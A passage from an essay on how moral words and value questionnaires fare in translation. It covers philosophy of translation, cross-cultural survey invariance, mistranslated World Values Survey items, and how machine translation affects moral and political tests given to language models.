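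Wu and Dunning collected evidence for hypocognition from several areas of psychology. Inexperienced doctors see fewer abnormalities in a lung X-ray than experts do, and chess novices remember far fewer positions from a game. But experts have had years of practice, and a student who memorized the names of every lung disease would still read X-rays badly. Wu and Dunning's definition makes it even harder to separate the effect of lacking a word from the effect of lacking understanding. They define hypocognition as lacking a "cognitive or linguistic representation" of a concept, which covers both people who have the concept but no word for it and people who have the word but little understanding.

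Their examples from numbers and colors are more relevant. The Pirahã of the Amazon count "one, two, many". They can see which of two groups of objects is larger, but have trouble remembering which it was once the objects are out of sight. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers are quicker to tell two blues apart when the blues have different names. The advantage disappears if they have to repeat numbers to themselves while comparing the colors, which suggests they were silently using the words. In both cases a word seems to help people remember or compare things they can see without it.

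The Japanese word *amae*, which has no English equivalent, refers to the pleasant feeling of presuming on someone's affection, for example by asking for a favor you have no right to ask. Psychologists gave American and Japanese participants stories in which a friend made such a request, made no request, or asked somebody else. Both groups felt happier when the friend asked them, and thought the friend felt closer to them. Only the Americans also felt more in control. The Americans therefore had much of the feeling without the word, though perhaps not exactly the same one.

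The best moral example I know of in English is "sexual harassment", which had no established name before 1975.

Carmita Wood, an office worker at Cornell University, applied for unemployment benefits after a professor's advances had driven her out of her job. Asked why she had left, she could only give "personal reasons", as the philosopher Miranda Fricker recounts in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Wood knew that the professor had treated her badly, so she did not need the phrase "sexual harassment" to object. But once activists had chosen that name, other women could recognize their own experiences in it and lawyers could argue about it. The activists also held meetings and campaigned, so it is impossible to say how much of the change was due to the name.

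### Quine, Davidson and MacIntyre

Philosophers have asked the more basic question of what it would mean for two words to express the same concept. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language is completely unknown. They say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, so the linguist translates it as "rabbit". But "undetached rabbit part" would fit equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same *gavagai* as that, but only after working out how to say "the same as" in their language. If the phrase the linguist chooses actually means "part of the same animal as", the answers will fit "undetached rabbit part" too.

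Quine concluded that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. This thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, applies to words for rabbits as much as to words for honor, so it gives no special reason to think moral words are untranslatable. But if Quine was right, having the same concept may be nothing more than using words in matching ways.

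Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that the idea of a wholly untranslatable set of concepts makes no sense. To interpret strangers, we have to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time, and we can only start by assuming they are right about most things. If we could translate nothing they said, we would have no reason to think they were speaking a language. Davidson's argument allows for occasional gaps, but he thought no clear line separates a difference in concepts from a difference in opinions in such cases, because we could often describe the same disagreement either way.

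Alasdair MacIntyre replied in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) that Davidson had confused understanding a language with being able to translate it. A person can learn a second language as a child does, by living among its speakers, and then see that some of what they say can't be translated into the first. One of MacIntyre's examples is a city in Northern Ireland whose Irish name, *Doire Columcille*, recalls the oak grove where Saint Columba founded a monastery, and whose English name, "Londonderry", recalls the seventeenth-century English settlement. Each name belongs to a community with its own account of whose place it is. MacIntyre thought words for justice could differ between traditions in a similar way.

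The last few sentences explained the Irish name in English, but MacIntyre would say they did not translate it, since a speaker who uses the name does not stop to explain it. The distinction may not matter much for a book, but it does for a questionnaire, because an item has no room for a paragraph about Saint Columba.

### Hare's missionary

R. M. Hare had a different way of deciding whether two moral words match. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that gives their word for "good". Suppose the book is right, and this is the most general word they use to commend people and things. The missionary applies it to people who are meek and gentle, but the cannibals apply it to bold warriors who collect many scalps.

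Hare argues that the missionary and the cannibals understand each other. They can disagree about which people to admire only because "good" and the cannibals' word for it are used for the same purpose. If "good" simply meant "meek and gentle", the cannibals' word would be a mistranslation, and they would have nothing to argue about.

On this view, different lists of examples do not prove that *bu daode* is a bad translation of "immoral". If both were their language's most general word for condemning conduct, Chinese students who named spitting and Australians who named stealing would have had different moral priorities. But most of the Beijing students did not call killing *bu daode*, though they still called it wrong, so they had a more general way to condemn an act. "Immoral" is not perfectly general either, since 19 percent of the Western students did not apply it to killing. Both words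 seem to be a little thick, and Hare's test works best for thin ones. To compare what people condemn, a translator following Hare would start from whatever term Chinese speakers apply to every act they condemn.

The missionary also has to discover that the cannibals use their word to commend. This means watching whom they praise, whom they imitate and what they teach their children. If the missionary could see no point in anything they praised, it would be hard to be sure that they were praising at all. So in practice, Hare's test depends on some agreement about what is good.

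### How much do people agree about what is good?

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for such agreement in anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies. They expected people everywhere to approve of seven kinds of cooperation: helping family, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. They read 3,460 paragraphs and found 962 cases in which one of these was described as good or bad, and in 961 of them it was described as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired people for stealing openly because it showed that they were not afraid. Seven other paragraphs reported that the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

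The result is less striking than 961 out of 962 sounds. The average society had evidence for only 4.4 of the seven behaviors, so Curry and colleagues mainly found a lack of counterexamples. Their coders also counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. "Loyalty" is a thick moral term, so an anthropologist who used it to describe a custom had already added some approval in English. Still, if many societies despised people for helping their families, these records would probably contain more than one exception.

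Purzycki and colleagues had more than 600 people at eight sites list up to five behaviors that make someone a good person and up to five that make someone bad. They scored each answer by how early it came. If a person gives *n* answers, the one in position *k* scores (*n* + 1 − *k*)/*n*, so the second of five answers scores 0.8. An answer scores 0 for anyone who doesn't give it, and its average score over everyone at a site is its salience there. The table shows the most salient answers, leaving out those that only repeated the question, such as "has a good heart".

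| Site | Good person | Bad person |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal Tanna, Vanuatu | Generous (0.40) | Theft (0.46) |
| Inland Tanna, Vanuatu | Hospitable (0.45) | Theft (0.37) |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Loving (0.40) | Murder (0.34) |
| Lovu, Fiji | Honest (0.38) | Theft (0.36) |
| Yasawa, Fiji | Goes to church (0.39) | Theft (0.33) |
| Mauritius | Speaks well (0.33) | Violence (0.30) |
| Marajó, Brazil | Helpful (0.18) | Ignorance or arrogance (0.14) |
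| Tyva Republic, Russia | Honest (0.28) | Dishonesty (0.35) |

Across all the sites, generosity, helpfulness and honesty were the most salient good qualities, and theft, dishonesty and violence were the most salient bad ones. The local answers are harder to fit into existing theories. The Brazilian answer was *ignorante*, which on Marajó describes someone who ignores other people's opinions and thinks their own are better. An English coder who saw only "ignorant" might have thought it meant uneducated.

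These lists also show why it is risky to infer that people lack a concept because they didn't list it. Among the people who also played an economic game for the study, 40 of 76 in Lovu listed honesty as a good quality, but only one of 76 in inland Tanna did. The other 75 surely knew what honesty was, but they could give only five answers and thought of other things first.

### Comparing word meanings on a large scale

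Two other projects compared words instead of opinions. Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2019) used the fact that languages often have one word for two meanings, such as a Persian word that covers both grief and regret. They recorded which of 24 emotion concepts shared a word in 2,474 languages from 20 language families, assuming that people tend to give one name to things they find similar.

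The patterns varied a great deal between language families. Anxiety was closely connected with fear in some and with grief in others, and nearby families tended to have similar patterns. But everywhere, pleasant emotions tended to share words with other pleasant ones, and calm emotions with calm ones. A shared word is only indirect evidence about concepts, since English speakers don't confuse a right turn with a right answer. Such accidents should matter less across thousands of languages, but they could be misleading in any single language.

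Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They used a program that represents each word by the contexts in which it appears, then checked whether a word and its translation had similar neighbors. Number words matched best, and words for time and kinship also matched well. Words for common actions, artifacts and natural things matched less closely, although they might seem the easiest to translate because people can point to what they name. Translations also matched better between languages whose speakers had similar cultures.

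This suggests that partial equivalents are normal and that moral words are not a special problem. But most of the words were not moral terms, and neither project tested which acts people would call shameful or unfair. Two words can appear near similar words in a large body of text and still differ in whether they apply to the one case described in a questionnaire.

### What a questionnaire needs

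The anthropologist Catherine Lutz studied an emotion that the people of Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll, call *song*. It resembles anger, but people can be *song* only if someone else has done wrong, for example by refusing to share. If two people quarrel, only one can really be *song*, and they may argue about which. Ifaluk has other words for the irritability of a sick person and for the anger that builds up through small annoyances, but no general word for anger.

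Mallon and Stich (1999), in *The Odd Couple*, argue that whether the Ifaluk have the concept of anger depends on one's theory of meaning. If a word like "anger" gets its meaning from the whole network of beliefs and customs around it, the Ifaluk lack the concept because their network is different, but they have it if the word refers to a psychological mechanism that all humans share. People could agree about everything that happens on Ifaluk and still disagree about whether the Ifaluk have the concept.

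Researchers who want to compare answers don't have to settle this. They need two wordings whose answers depend on the same features of a case. "How angry would his neighbor be?" and a question using *song* might work equally well for a story about a man who refuses to share his catch, but they would not for a story about a man who stubs his toe, because nobody has done wrong. So the two words can be interchangeable in one test and not in another, whether or not they express the same concept.

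We can test whether words for shame track the same thing in different languages, even if we can't test whether their speakers share a concept. Sznycer and colleagues (2018) studied shame among 899 people in 15 small communities with very different languages. They compared how much shame people would feel about various acts with how badly others in the same community would think of someone who did them. The average correlation was 0.84, so the words for shame seem to track the loss of other people's good opinion in each place.

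That makes them suitable for only some comparisons. Spanish students rarely expected a thief to feel *vergüenza*, so asking about it would be a poor way to measure what they think of theft, even if *vergüenza* tracks disgrace very well. A high correlation also doesn't show that people use the scale the same way. If everyone in one community gave shame ratings two points lower, the correlation there would stay the same, but its lower average would make its people look much less ashamed.

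## What happens to value questionnaires when people answer them in translation?

Psychologists can look for shifts like the two-point drop in shame ratings in the answers themselves. They start from a simple model of how a person arrives at an answer:

answer = intercept + loading × construct + error

If the construct is respect for authority, the loading is how much the answer to a statement rises when that respect rises by one unit. The intercept is the average answer among people who score zero on the construct, so it shows how easy the statement is to agree with. The error is everything else that affects a single answer, such as a moment's inattention.

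Every item has an intercept and a loading, and a translator can change either. If the translated statement is so bland that nearly everyone agrees with it, the intercept goes up and the loading goes down, because people with very different values give the same answer.

Tests of measurement invariance compare these numbers between groups, one step at a time.

| What is equal in every group | Technical name | What researchers can compare |
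|---|---|---|
| Structure: the same items belong to the same constructs | Configural invariance | Which items go together |
| Structure and loadings | Metric invariance | How a value relates to age, religion or voting |
| Structure, loadings and intercepts | Scalar invariance | Average scores |

To test the loadings, researchers fit the model twice, once with separate loadings for each group and once with the same loadings for all. If the second version fits the answers almost as well, they treat the loadings as equal and then test the intercepts the same way. Many settle for partial invariance, which requires only two items per construct to pass.

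### A difference that isn't there

Suppose English speakers and speakers of another language have the same respect for authority, with an average construct score of 2 in both groups. Both groups give three statements from the MFQ-2 authority scale a rating of 1 to 5. The translator has used a stronger word for "obedience", closer to "submission", which people are less willing to call a virtue. The numbers in the table are invented.

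| Statement (shortened) | Loading | English intercept | Other intercept | English average | Other average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience to parents is an important virtue | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Children should learn respect for authority | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| We all need to learn from our elders | 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The English speakers average 3.73 over the three statements and the other group 3.53. A researcher who assumed equal intercepts would attribute this 0.2 gap to values. Dividing it by the average loading of 0.8, they would conclude that English speakers have 0.25 units more respect for authority, although the true difference is zero. A bigger sample would make the mistake more convincing, because it would reduce the random error but not the gap.

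Comparisons within each language group are still sound. If older people score 3 on the construct and younger people score 2, their answers to the first statement differ by 0.8 in both languages. Equal loadings are therefore enough to study how age relates to a value.

The researcher could find the bad item because the whole gap comes from one statement. A real difference of 0.25 would have appeared in all three statements, as gaps of about 0.20, 0.23 and 0.18. But if the translator had instead made the top answer, "describes me extremely well", sound more extreme than it does in English, all three averages would have dropped by similar amounts, and the result would look almost exactly like a real difference in values. So a questionnaire can pass the test even when translation shifts the answers to every item about equally.

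### Countries that share a language

If translation causes many of these problems, countries that share a language should pass the tests more often than countries that don't. Davidov and De Beuckelaer checked this in *How Harmful are Survey Translations?* (2010), using the European Social Survey, which includes 21 of Schwartz's portraits. They used answers from about 17,000 people in 2004–05 and about 17,000 more in 2006–07, in ten countries or parts of countries where people answered in English, French, German or Dutch.

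In every country, the researchers had to merge power with achievement, tradition with conformity, and benevolence with universalism (concern for all people and for nature), because the portraits could not separate all ten of Schwartz's values. When they compared all ten places at once, the structure was the same and enough of the loadings were equal, but the intercepts differed too much to meet even the looser standard of partial invariance. By the usual rules, this means researchers should not rank the ten places by their average scores.

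Comparing ten groups at once is a hard test, so Davidov and De Beuckelaer also compared places in pairs. They randomly drew 30 pairs with different languages and used all 16 available pairs with the same language, eight from each round of the survey. The table shows how often values failed the test for comparing averages.

| | Different languages | Same language |
|---|---|---|
| At least one value failed | 73% | 50% |
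| At least two values failed | 33% | 13% |
| At least three values failed | 20% | 0% |

Hedonism failed most often. One of its two portraits describes a man who likes to "spoil" himself (the quotation marks are in the English original), and translators may have chosen words that sound more or less selfish than the English.

The result fits the idea that translation makes answers less comparable, but there were few pairs and many of the pairs had a country in common, so part of the difference could be chance. Countries that share a language also tend to share more of their culture, as Davidov and De Beuckelaer point out. They cite an earlier study that gives the translation explanation a little more support. It found equal intercepts across Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, which are far apart, but never across groups of countries that used several languages. However, all the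 participants worked for one multinational company, and the questions were about their workplace.

The 50 percent in the last column is as interesting as the gap. Britain matched Ireland on every value in both rounds, and the Netherlands matched Dutch-speaking Belgium. All the failures to match were between places that shared French or German. Translation between languages can't explain why Germans, Austrians and German-speaking Swiss answered differently from one another.

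### The record of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire

If moral foundations theory is right, the five-part structure of the original questionnaire should appear in every country. Atari and colleagues review several attempts to find it. Even the structure differed between Iran and the United States. A 20-item short version also failed among students across 27 countries. In each of the first nine countries, the model estimated a correlation of more than 1 between some pair of foundations, which is impossible. This usually means the items don't measure the two foundations separately.

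The researchers then rearranged the items to fit the answers from those nine countries. The new arrangement worked in six of the next nine, but the fit became much worse when the researchers required equal loadings, and worse again with equal intercepts. It worked in only two of the last nine countries.

Translators can't have caused all of this, because the first nine countries included the United States, India and Kenya, where students answered in English.

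The Dutch version did no better. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave the 20 items to 1,496 students in Ghent, Belgium, after one person had translated them and another had translated them back. The five scales had reliabilities between 0.41 and 0.53, below the minimum of 0.70 that researchers usually want. The five-part model could not be estimated because fairness and purity were too closely correlated. A three-part model could be estimated, but it fit the answers poorly, and its loadings differed between women and men.

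The same students answered a second questionnaire, which asks how much money they would want for doing things like kicking a dog in the head. The answers range from nothing to a million euros, or "never for any amount of money". This time the five-part structure fitted well, and the loadings were equal for women and men. The reason may be that concrete acts are easier to judge than statements about what is morally relevant, but the answer format was different too. The five scales were also so highly correlated that they may mostly measure how readily a student says "never".

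By contrast, Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, used the short version in 30 societies and found the five-part structure in both Western and non-Western ones. But they sorted the societies into just two groups, which Atari and colleagues consider a mistake. If Japan and Nigeria are in the same group, comparing the two groups won't reveal how those countries differ. The loadings also differed between the groups, so even this favorable result doesn't justify comparing average scores.

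MFQ-2 has a much better record. Atari and colleagues tested it on 3,902 adults in 19 countries, using local versions that professional translators produced and independent bilinguals checked. The new six-part structure held. Exact equality is almost impossible with so many countries, so the team used alignment, a method that looks for a solution in which most loadings and intercepts are nearly equal and a few are very different. By convention, researchers may compare averages if no more than 25 percent are different.

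| Foundation | Loadings that differed | Intercepts that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0% | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 0% | 11.4% |
| Authority | 0% | 16.7% |
| Equality | 0% | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 0% | 24.6% |
| Purity | 2.6% | 39.5% |

Five foundations passed the test of whether scores can be compared across countries, which allowed up to 25 percent of intercepts to differ. Purity failed. Loyalty passed narrowly. Its six items in 19 countries make 114 intercepts, of which 28 differed, and one more would have put it over the limit. Because the 25 percent limit is arbitrary, it would be more sensible to treat care as safe to compare and loyalty as doubtful than to treat both as approved.

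Atari and colleagues traced much of the problem with purity to Argentina, where all six intercepts were unusual, and Chile, where four were. People in Colombia, Mexico and Peru also answered in Spanish, so the choice of Spanish words is unlikely to be the main reason. One might have expected the trouble to be in Arabic or Japanese, because the worst purity item is that the human body should be treated like a temple, a metaphor familiar to Christians from the New Testament.

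*The immorality of too much money* (Trager and Atari, 2025) reports reliabilities for MFQ-2 in 20 countries. Purity was again the least reliable scale, averaging 0.72 against 0.86 for care, and was lowest in Japan and Saudi Arabia, at 0.65. Without the 449 Americans, the sample is the same size as the earlier one and comes from the same 19 countries, so these are almost certainly the same people and the result isn't independent confirmation. Even high reliability wouldn't show that averages are comparable. In the invented example, the word for "submission" could lower everybody's answer by the same amount without changing the scale's reliability.

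Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) published their plan for testing a German version, *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, before collecting any data. Two people translated the items separately, the team combined their versions, and a third person translated the result back into English. The team will recruit about 1,200 Germans and expects that purity and loyalty may work less well in a secular country. The plan refers to a seven-point answer scale, while the original has five points. If the final version keeps seven, its raw averages will not be comparable with those from other countries, even if the translation is good.

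Researchers sometimes compare average scores even after a test shows that a questionnaire doesn't work the same way in each group. In *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse*, Lee, Lehmann and colleagues (2023) asked 524 health professionals in California, France and China to rate six statements, including "People who use alcohol or other drugs are immoral." The statements had the same factor structure in all three places, but their loadings, which measure how strongly each statement is related to the underlying factor, differed. The team warned that the statements measured somewhat different things in each place, yet still reported that the Chinese professionals had the highest average. These professionals may have judged drug users more harshly, but if the Chinese version used *bu daode* for "immoral", some of them may have been agreeing that drug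 users behave in an uncivilized way.

### Army rule in Vietnam

Sometimes a translation is wrong. The World Values Survey asks people whether "having the army rule" would be a good way to govern their country. In 2001, 99 percent of respondents in Vietnam said yes, but about five years later only a third did.

The sociologist Charles Kurzman looked into this for the political science site Good Authority. An expert on Vietnam told him that the 2001 questionnaire had asked about *vai trò của quân đội*, "the role of the military". People who approved of the army's role were apparently counted as supporters of military government. Kurzman found similar mistakes in other countries.

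| Country | First wording | Approved | Next wording | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | The role of the military | 99% | Not found | One third |
| Iran | Strong government | Five sixths | Military government | One third |
| Albania | Having military rules | Five sixths | Having a military regime | One eighth |
| Indonesia | Having clear rules concerning the armed forces | 96% | The same, without "clear" | 95% |
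| Jordan | Army rule | 59% | Army rule | 74% |

Kurzman couldn't find the later Vietnamese wording, so he inferred that somebody had corrected the translation. Other questions in the same list make this very likely. In 2001, the Vietnamese version asked about "the role of a leader" where the English asked about a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections. Approval fell from 99 percent in that survey to 9 percent in the later one. Approval of democracy, which people could support under either wording, stayed above 90 percent.

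These before-and-after figures are better evidence about wording than most comparisons between countries, because a country's culture rarely changes that much in five years. But opinions can change quickly. In Pakistan, support for army rule fell from 40 percent in 1997 to 4 percent in 2001. A military coup took place between the two surveys, and Kurzman could not find the questionnaires to check whether the wording had changed as well.

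The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found a weak correlation between a country's support for democracy and its political institutions, and noted that it existed only because of Vietnam. They suggested that the Vietnamese figures needed a different interpretation because the army there is a symbol of national liberation. This cultural explanation was reasonable, but the figures were probably due to a translator's error that nobody had noticed yet.

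Smaller changes in wording can matter too. The survey also asks which qualities children should learn at home. In Peru, 16 percent chose unselfishness in 1996, when the Spanish wording meant "thinking of others, altruism". In 2001 the wording was *solidaridad*, and 50 percent chose it.

### What back-translation misses

Anyone who translated "the role of the military" back into English would have noticed the mistake. Back-translation is good at catching errors like this, but much worse at catching partial equivalents, because a back-translator chooses the closest English word even if it isn't very close.

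Suppose a moral word in one language covers ten kinds of act, and a word in another language covers four of these and six others. If neither word has a closer match in the other language, a bilingual will translate each as the other. Translating the first word and then translating it back will return the original word, even though speakers of the two languages would disagree about whether it applies to 12 of the 16 kinds of act.

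This is how the Malayalam word for shame could pass back-translation, and how nearly all the bilinguals could pair "immoral" with *bu daode*.

A skilled back-translator can also unintentionally hide a bad translation. If a sentence is clumsy but clear, they will probably turn it into good English, and the researcher will never see how odd it sounded. Translators who know this check is coming also have a reason to prefer literal words, which are more likely to come back unchanged.

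A German experiment tested whether the way a question is translated affects the answers. Its data, in GESIS's *Back translation vs. team translation approach*, come from a web survey that gave different people different German versions of the same English questions. Some versions came from simple back-translation and others from a team of translators working together. For some questions, the researchers also asked people what they had been thinking of.

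One question was about pollution in the respondent's neighborhood. The back-translated version used *Nachbarschaft*, the literal equivalent, and 8 percent of people thought of their neighbors instead of the area. Nobody did when the question used the team's word, *Wohngegend*, "the area where you live". The average answers were still the same because the few people who thought of their neighbors made little difference.

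Another question was about limiting immigration to protect the national "way of life". One German version translated the phrase as "culture" and the other as "way of living". "Culture" made more people think of language and basic values, but again the averages didn't differ. People who mentioned basic values tended to be more hostile to immigration, but so did people whose answers didn't fit the question, and those answers were more common with "way of living". The two effects may have canceled out.

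A third question, about anger at differences in wealth, did produce different averages. The two versions translated "wealth", "angry" and the top answer differently, so it is impossible to say which translation was responsible. These results are more reassuring for researchers who only want an average than for those who want to know what the average means.

### One questionnaire in 32 German versions

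A larger experiment shows how much survey results depend on the individual translator. Tsai, Lechner and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Translator Backgrounds and Machine Translation on Statistical Properties*, asked 16 professional translators and 16 social scientists to translate an English questionnaire into German, either from scratch or by correcting a machine translation. About 250 people then answered each of the 32 versions in web surveys, and the team compared the averages with those from the official German translation.

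The averages varied between versions, sometimes substantially. With 250 answers, chance alone will often move an average by a tenth of a standard deviation, so small differences mean little. But because everyone answered in German, the large differences can't come from a difference between German and English-speaking culture, as they could in a comparison between countries.

Versions based on corrected machine translation were closer to the official one, and to each other, than versions translated from scratch. Among those translated from scratch, the ones by social scientists were more likely to produce averages far from the rest, which suggests that knowing a questionnaire's subject doesn't make someone good at translating it.

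When reviewers missed an error in the machine translation, the answers shifted in a consistent direction, whether the reviewers were professionals or social scientists. Independent translators tend to make different mistakes, so comparing their versions can reveal errors. If they all start from the same machine output, they may all leave the same mistake in place, and their agreement will look like a sign of quality. The official translation is also only a benchmark, so a version could match it closely and still differ from the English.

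### When the wording is not to blame

Unequal intercepts can have causes other than a bad translation, and *Cross Cultural Questionnaire Design* (Repke, 2024) lists several. The construct may differ between cultures, as when one group thinks of filial duty as obedience and another as care. The samples may differ in age, sex or education. One group may complete the survey online while another talks to an interviewer. People also have different response styles, meaning habits such as agreeing with most statements or preferring the ends of the scale.

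Several of these could have affected the studies above. The share of women among students in the 27-country study ranged from 23 percent in Bangladesh to 88 percent in Poland. Women and men in Ghent answered the same questionnaire differently in the same language, so part of any gap between Bangladesh and Poland could come from the different proportions of women and men.

Response style is especially hard to separate from wording. If people in one country tend to choose an answer half a point higher regardless of the statement, every intercept there rises by half a point. A milder translation of the top answer could have the same effect. The invariance test would give the same result in both cases and might not detect either problem.

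The strongest evidence that wording affects answers therefore comes from studies that changed the words and kept the population the same, such as the German experiments. These show that translators' choices can change an average score, but not how much of the difference between two particular countries comes from translation. To measure that, Davidov and De Beuckelaer would need data from many more countries that share a language but have very different cultures, and they knew of no such data on values.

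A failed test also doesn't prove that a difference between two averages is false. Davidov and De Beuckelaer note that the inaccuracy may be smaller than the difference. In the invented example, one bad word produced a gap of 0.2. If two countries were 1.5 points apart on a five-point scale, several such words would not change which country scored higher, but they could easily reverse a gap of 0.15.

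## How much does machine translation change the moral tests given to language models?

Survey organizations can hire several translators and have them argue over a single word. Researchers who test language models rarely do this, because they may want thousands of test items in several languages. Machine translation is fast and cheap. For *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) paid about $200 to have a language model translate some 50,000 social media posts into Polish.

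### How a translated test is made

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) made the tests for *One Model, Many Morals* in a typical way, by translating existing collections of moral questions. They used the translation program SeamlessM4T-v2 to put two English collections, ETHICS and MoralExceptQA, and a Chinese one, CMoralEval, each into the other five of the study's six languages. A check suggested that the translations had largely kept the original meaning. The team then asked 13 models whether the action in each item was permissible and marked the replies against the original collection's reference answers, whatever language the model was working in.

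A moral word can change at any of these stages. The English item may itself be ambiguous in a way that English readers never notice. "Wrong" can mean "immoral" or "incorrect", and a translator has to choose between them even though the writer of the English test didn't. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) reports a French exam question in which "Wrong" had become *Faux*, or "false", so the English version called for a moral judgment and the French one for a factual judgment. A model answered the English version correctly and the French version incorrectly.

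Answer options are especially easy to mistranslate because they are short and give a translation program little context. Another exam question asked about two actions at once, and two of its options were "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong". In the Slovenian translation, both became "not wrong, not wrong".

Even if the questions are translated perfectly, the reference answers may not fit the new language. In Buchtel's study, only 11 percent of the Western students called spitting on a public street immoral, so an English test would probably have "not immoral" as its reference answer. If researchers keep that answer in a Chinese version that uses *bu daode*, a model that calls spitting *bu daode*, as 70 percent of the Beijing students did, will be marked wrong. Its low score would suggest that it reasons badly about morality in Chinese, even though it only used the word the way many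 Chinese people do.

### What a similarity score can miss

Nobody wants to read thousands of translations, so researchers often check them with a program that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. One such program, LaBSE, turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors, even if they are in different languages. If *a* is the vector for the English sentence and *b* the vector for its translation, the score is:

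similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity compares two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Skórski's posts and their Polish translations had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs. Researchers often treat 0.80 as the threshold for a good translation. Some support for that threshold comes from a large collection of English and Hindi sentences, in which nearly all pairs above 0.80 also did well on a second measure of quality.

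This score's weakness for moral items is that it covers the whole sentence. Suppose a much simpler program gave each word a vector in its own direction and added the vectors. "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue" has nine words. If a translation gets eight of them right and replaces "obedience" with an unrelated word, the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89, the same as Skórski's average.

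LaBSE improves on this by accounting for how words fit together, but it still compresses a whole sentence into one vector. Real mistranslations are also nearly always related to the original. The two Chinese wordings of this item discussed earlier, with *fucong* ("to obey") and *xiaoshun* (being good to one's parents), would probably both pass, even though Mei might answer 2 to one and 5 to the other.

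LaBSE was also trained on sentences paired with their translations. If translators nearly always use *bu daode* for "immoral", the program will place the two close together, even if people apply them to different acts. Like back-translation, it will tend not to flag the usual translation when that is only a partial equivalent.

Skórski's instructions to the translating model include an example of a small moral change. A sample post complains that men in power think they can "get away with anything", while the Polish version says they think they can do what they want. The two sentences are close in meaning and would very likely get a high score, but only the English implies that the men expect to escape punishment for doing wrong.

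High similarity between translations doesn't guarantee similar answers. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), the set of items with higher similarity between languages (0.79, against 0.71) produced larger changes in models' answers. The paper treats this as evidence that translation didn't cause the changes. It could also mean that similarity scores don't capture the differences that affect a model's answer.

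### Does moral content survive anyway?

Skórski has better evidence than similarity scores that machine translation often preserves moral content. Several people had read each English post and marked which moral foundations it expressed. Skórski trained one program to predict these labels from the English posts and another from the Polish translations, then measured how often each program ranked a post with a given label above one without it. The results in the two languages typically differed by only one or two percentage points.

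This result is encouraging for sorting large numbers of posts by the values they express, but it is less relevant to questionnaires. A post about loyalty contains many clues, so a program can miss one and still classify the post correctly, whereas a questionnaire item may depend on a single word. The labels came from people who had read the English, so the result doesn't show that Polish readers would find the same values in the translations. Skórski also acknowledges that slang, vulgarity and culturally loaded expressions were weak points.

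### Errors in tests with right answers

If a test item has a right answer, researchers can measure how much a bad translation lowers accuracy. Thellmann and colleagues did this with school science questions, math word problems and exam questions from many subjects, which the program DeepL had translated from English into other European languages. Eight models gave 4,993 answers to the translated items and also answered the English originals.

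Four language models checked the translations for errors, but they were not fully reliable. On a sample of 225 items, even the best of them, GPT-5.2, scored only 0.55 out of 1 for agreement with professional translators on where the errors were.

Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation contained an error. This estimate accounts for flaws in the English text and for whether the model had solved the item in English. Among items that a model had solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. Since GPT-5.2 found errors in the translations behind 63 percent of the answers, the loss across all answers was about 4 points. These are correlations, and an item that is hard to translate may be hard to answer for other reasons, but the comparison with English makes that explanation less likely.

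Thellmann and colleagues estimated that the models would have scored between 1 and 4.6 points higher without translation errors. The models' ranking would have stayed nearly the same, apparently because the errors lowered every model's score by about the same amount.

It would be risky to expect the same of a value test. When a Danish translation turned two miles into three kilometers, the math problem no longer had the same answer, so anyone who checked could see the mistake. No rating of "obedience to parents" is incorrect, so if the translation says "kindness" instead, the new rating will look like the model's opinion. Translation errors nearly always lower scores on a math test, but on a value test they could raise one model's score while lowering another's, so there is less reason to think the models' ranking would stay the same.

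### Two translations of one political questionnaire

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) compares two translations of the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements with no right answers. It places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10.

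Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large) rated every statement four times in each language, on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They answered the English questionnaire, the official Spanish and French versions, and DeepL's Spanish and French translations of the English. DeepL's wording differed from the official translation in 55 of the 62 Spanish statements.

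The average answers to the two versions had a correlation between 0.93 and 0.97 for every model and language except GPT-3.5 in French, where it was 0.83. With the official versions, the team found 13 shifts between languages that were robust, meaning they didn't depend on which statements were in the questionnaire. Twelve were still robust with DeepL's wording. Flaws in the official translations therefore can't be the main reason the models' scores changed with the language.

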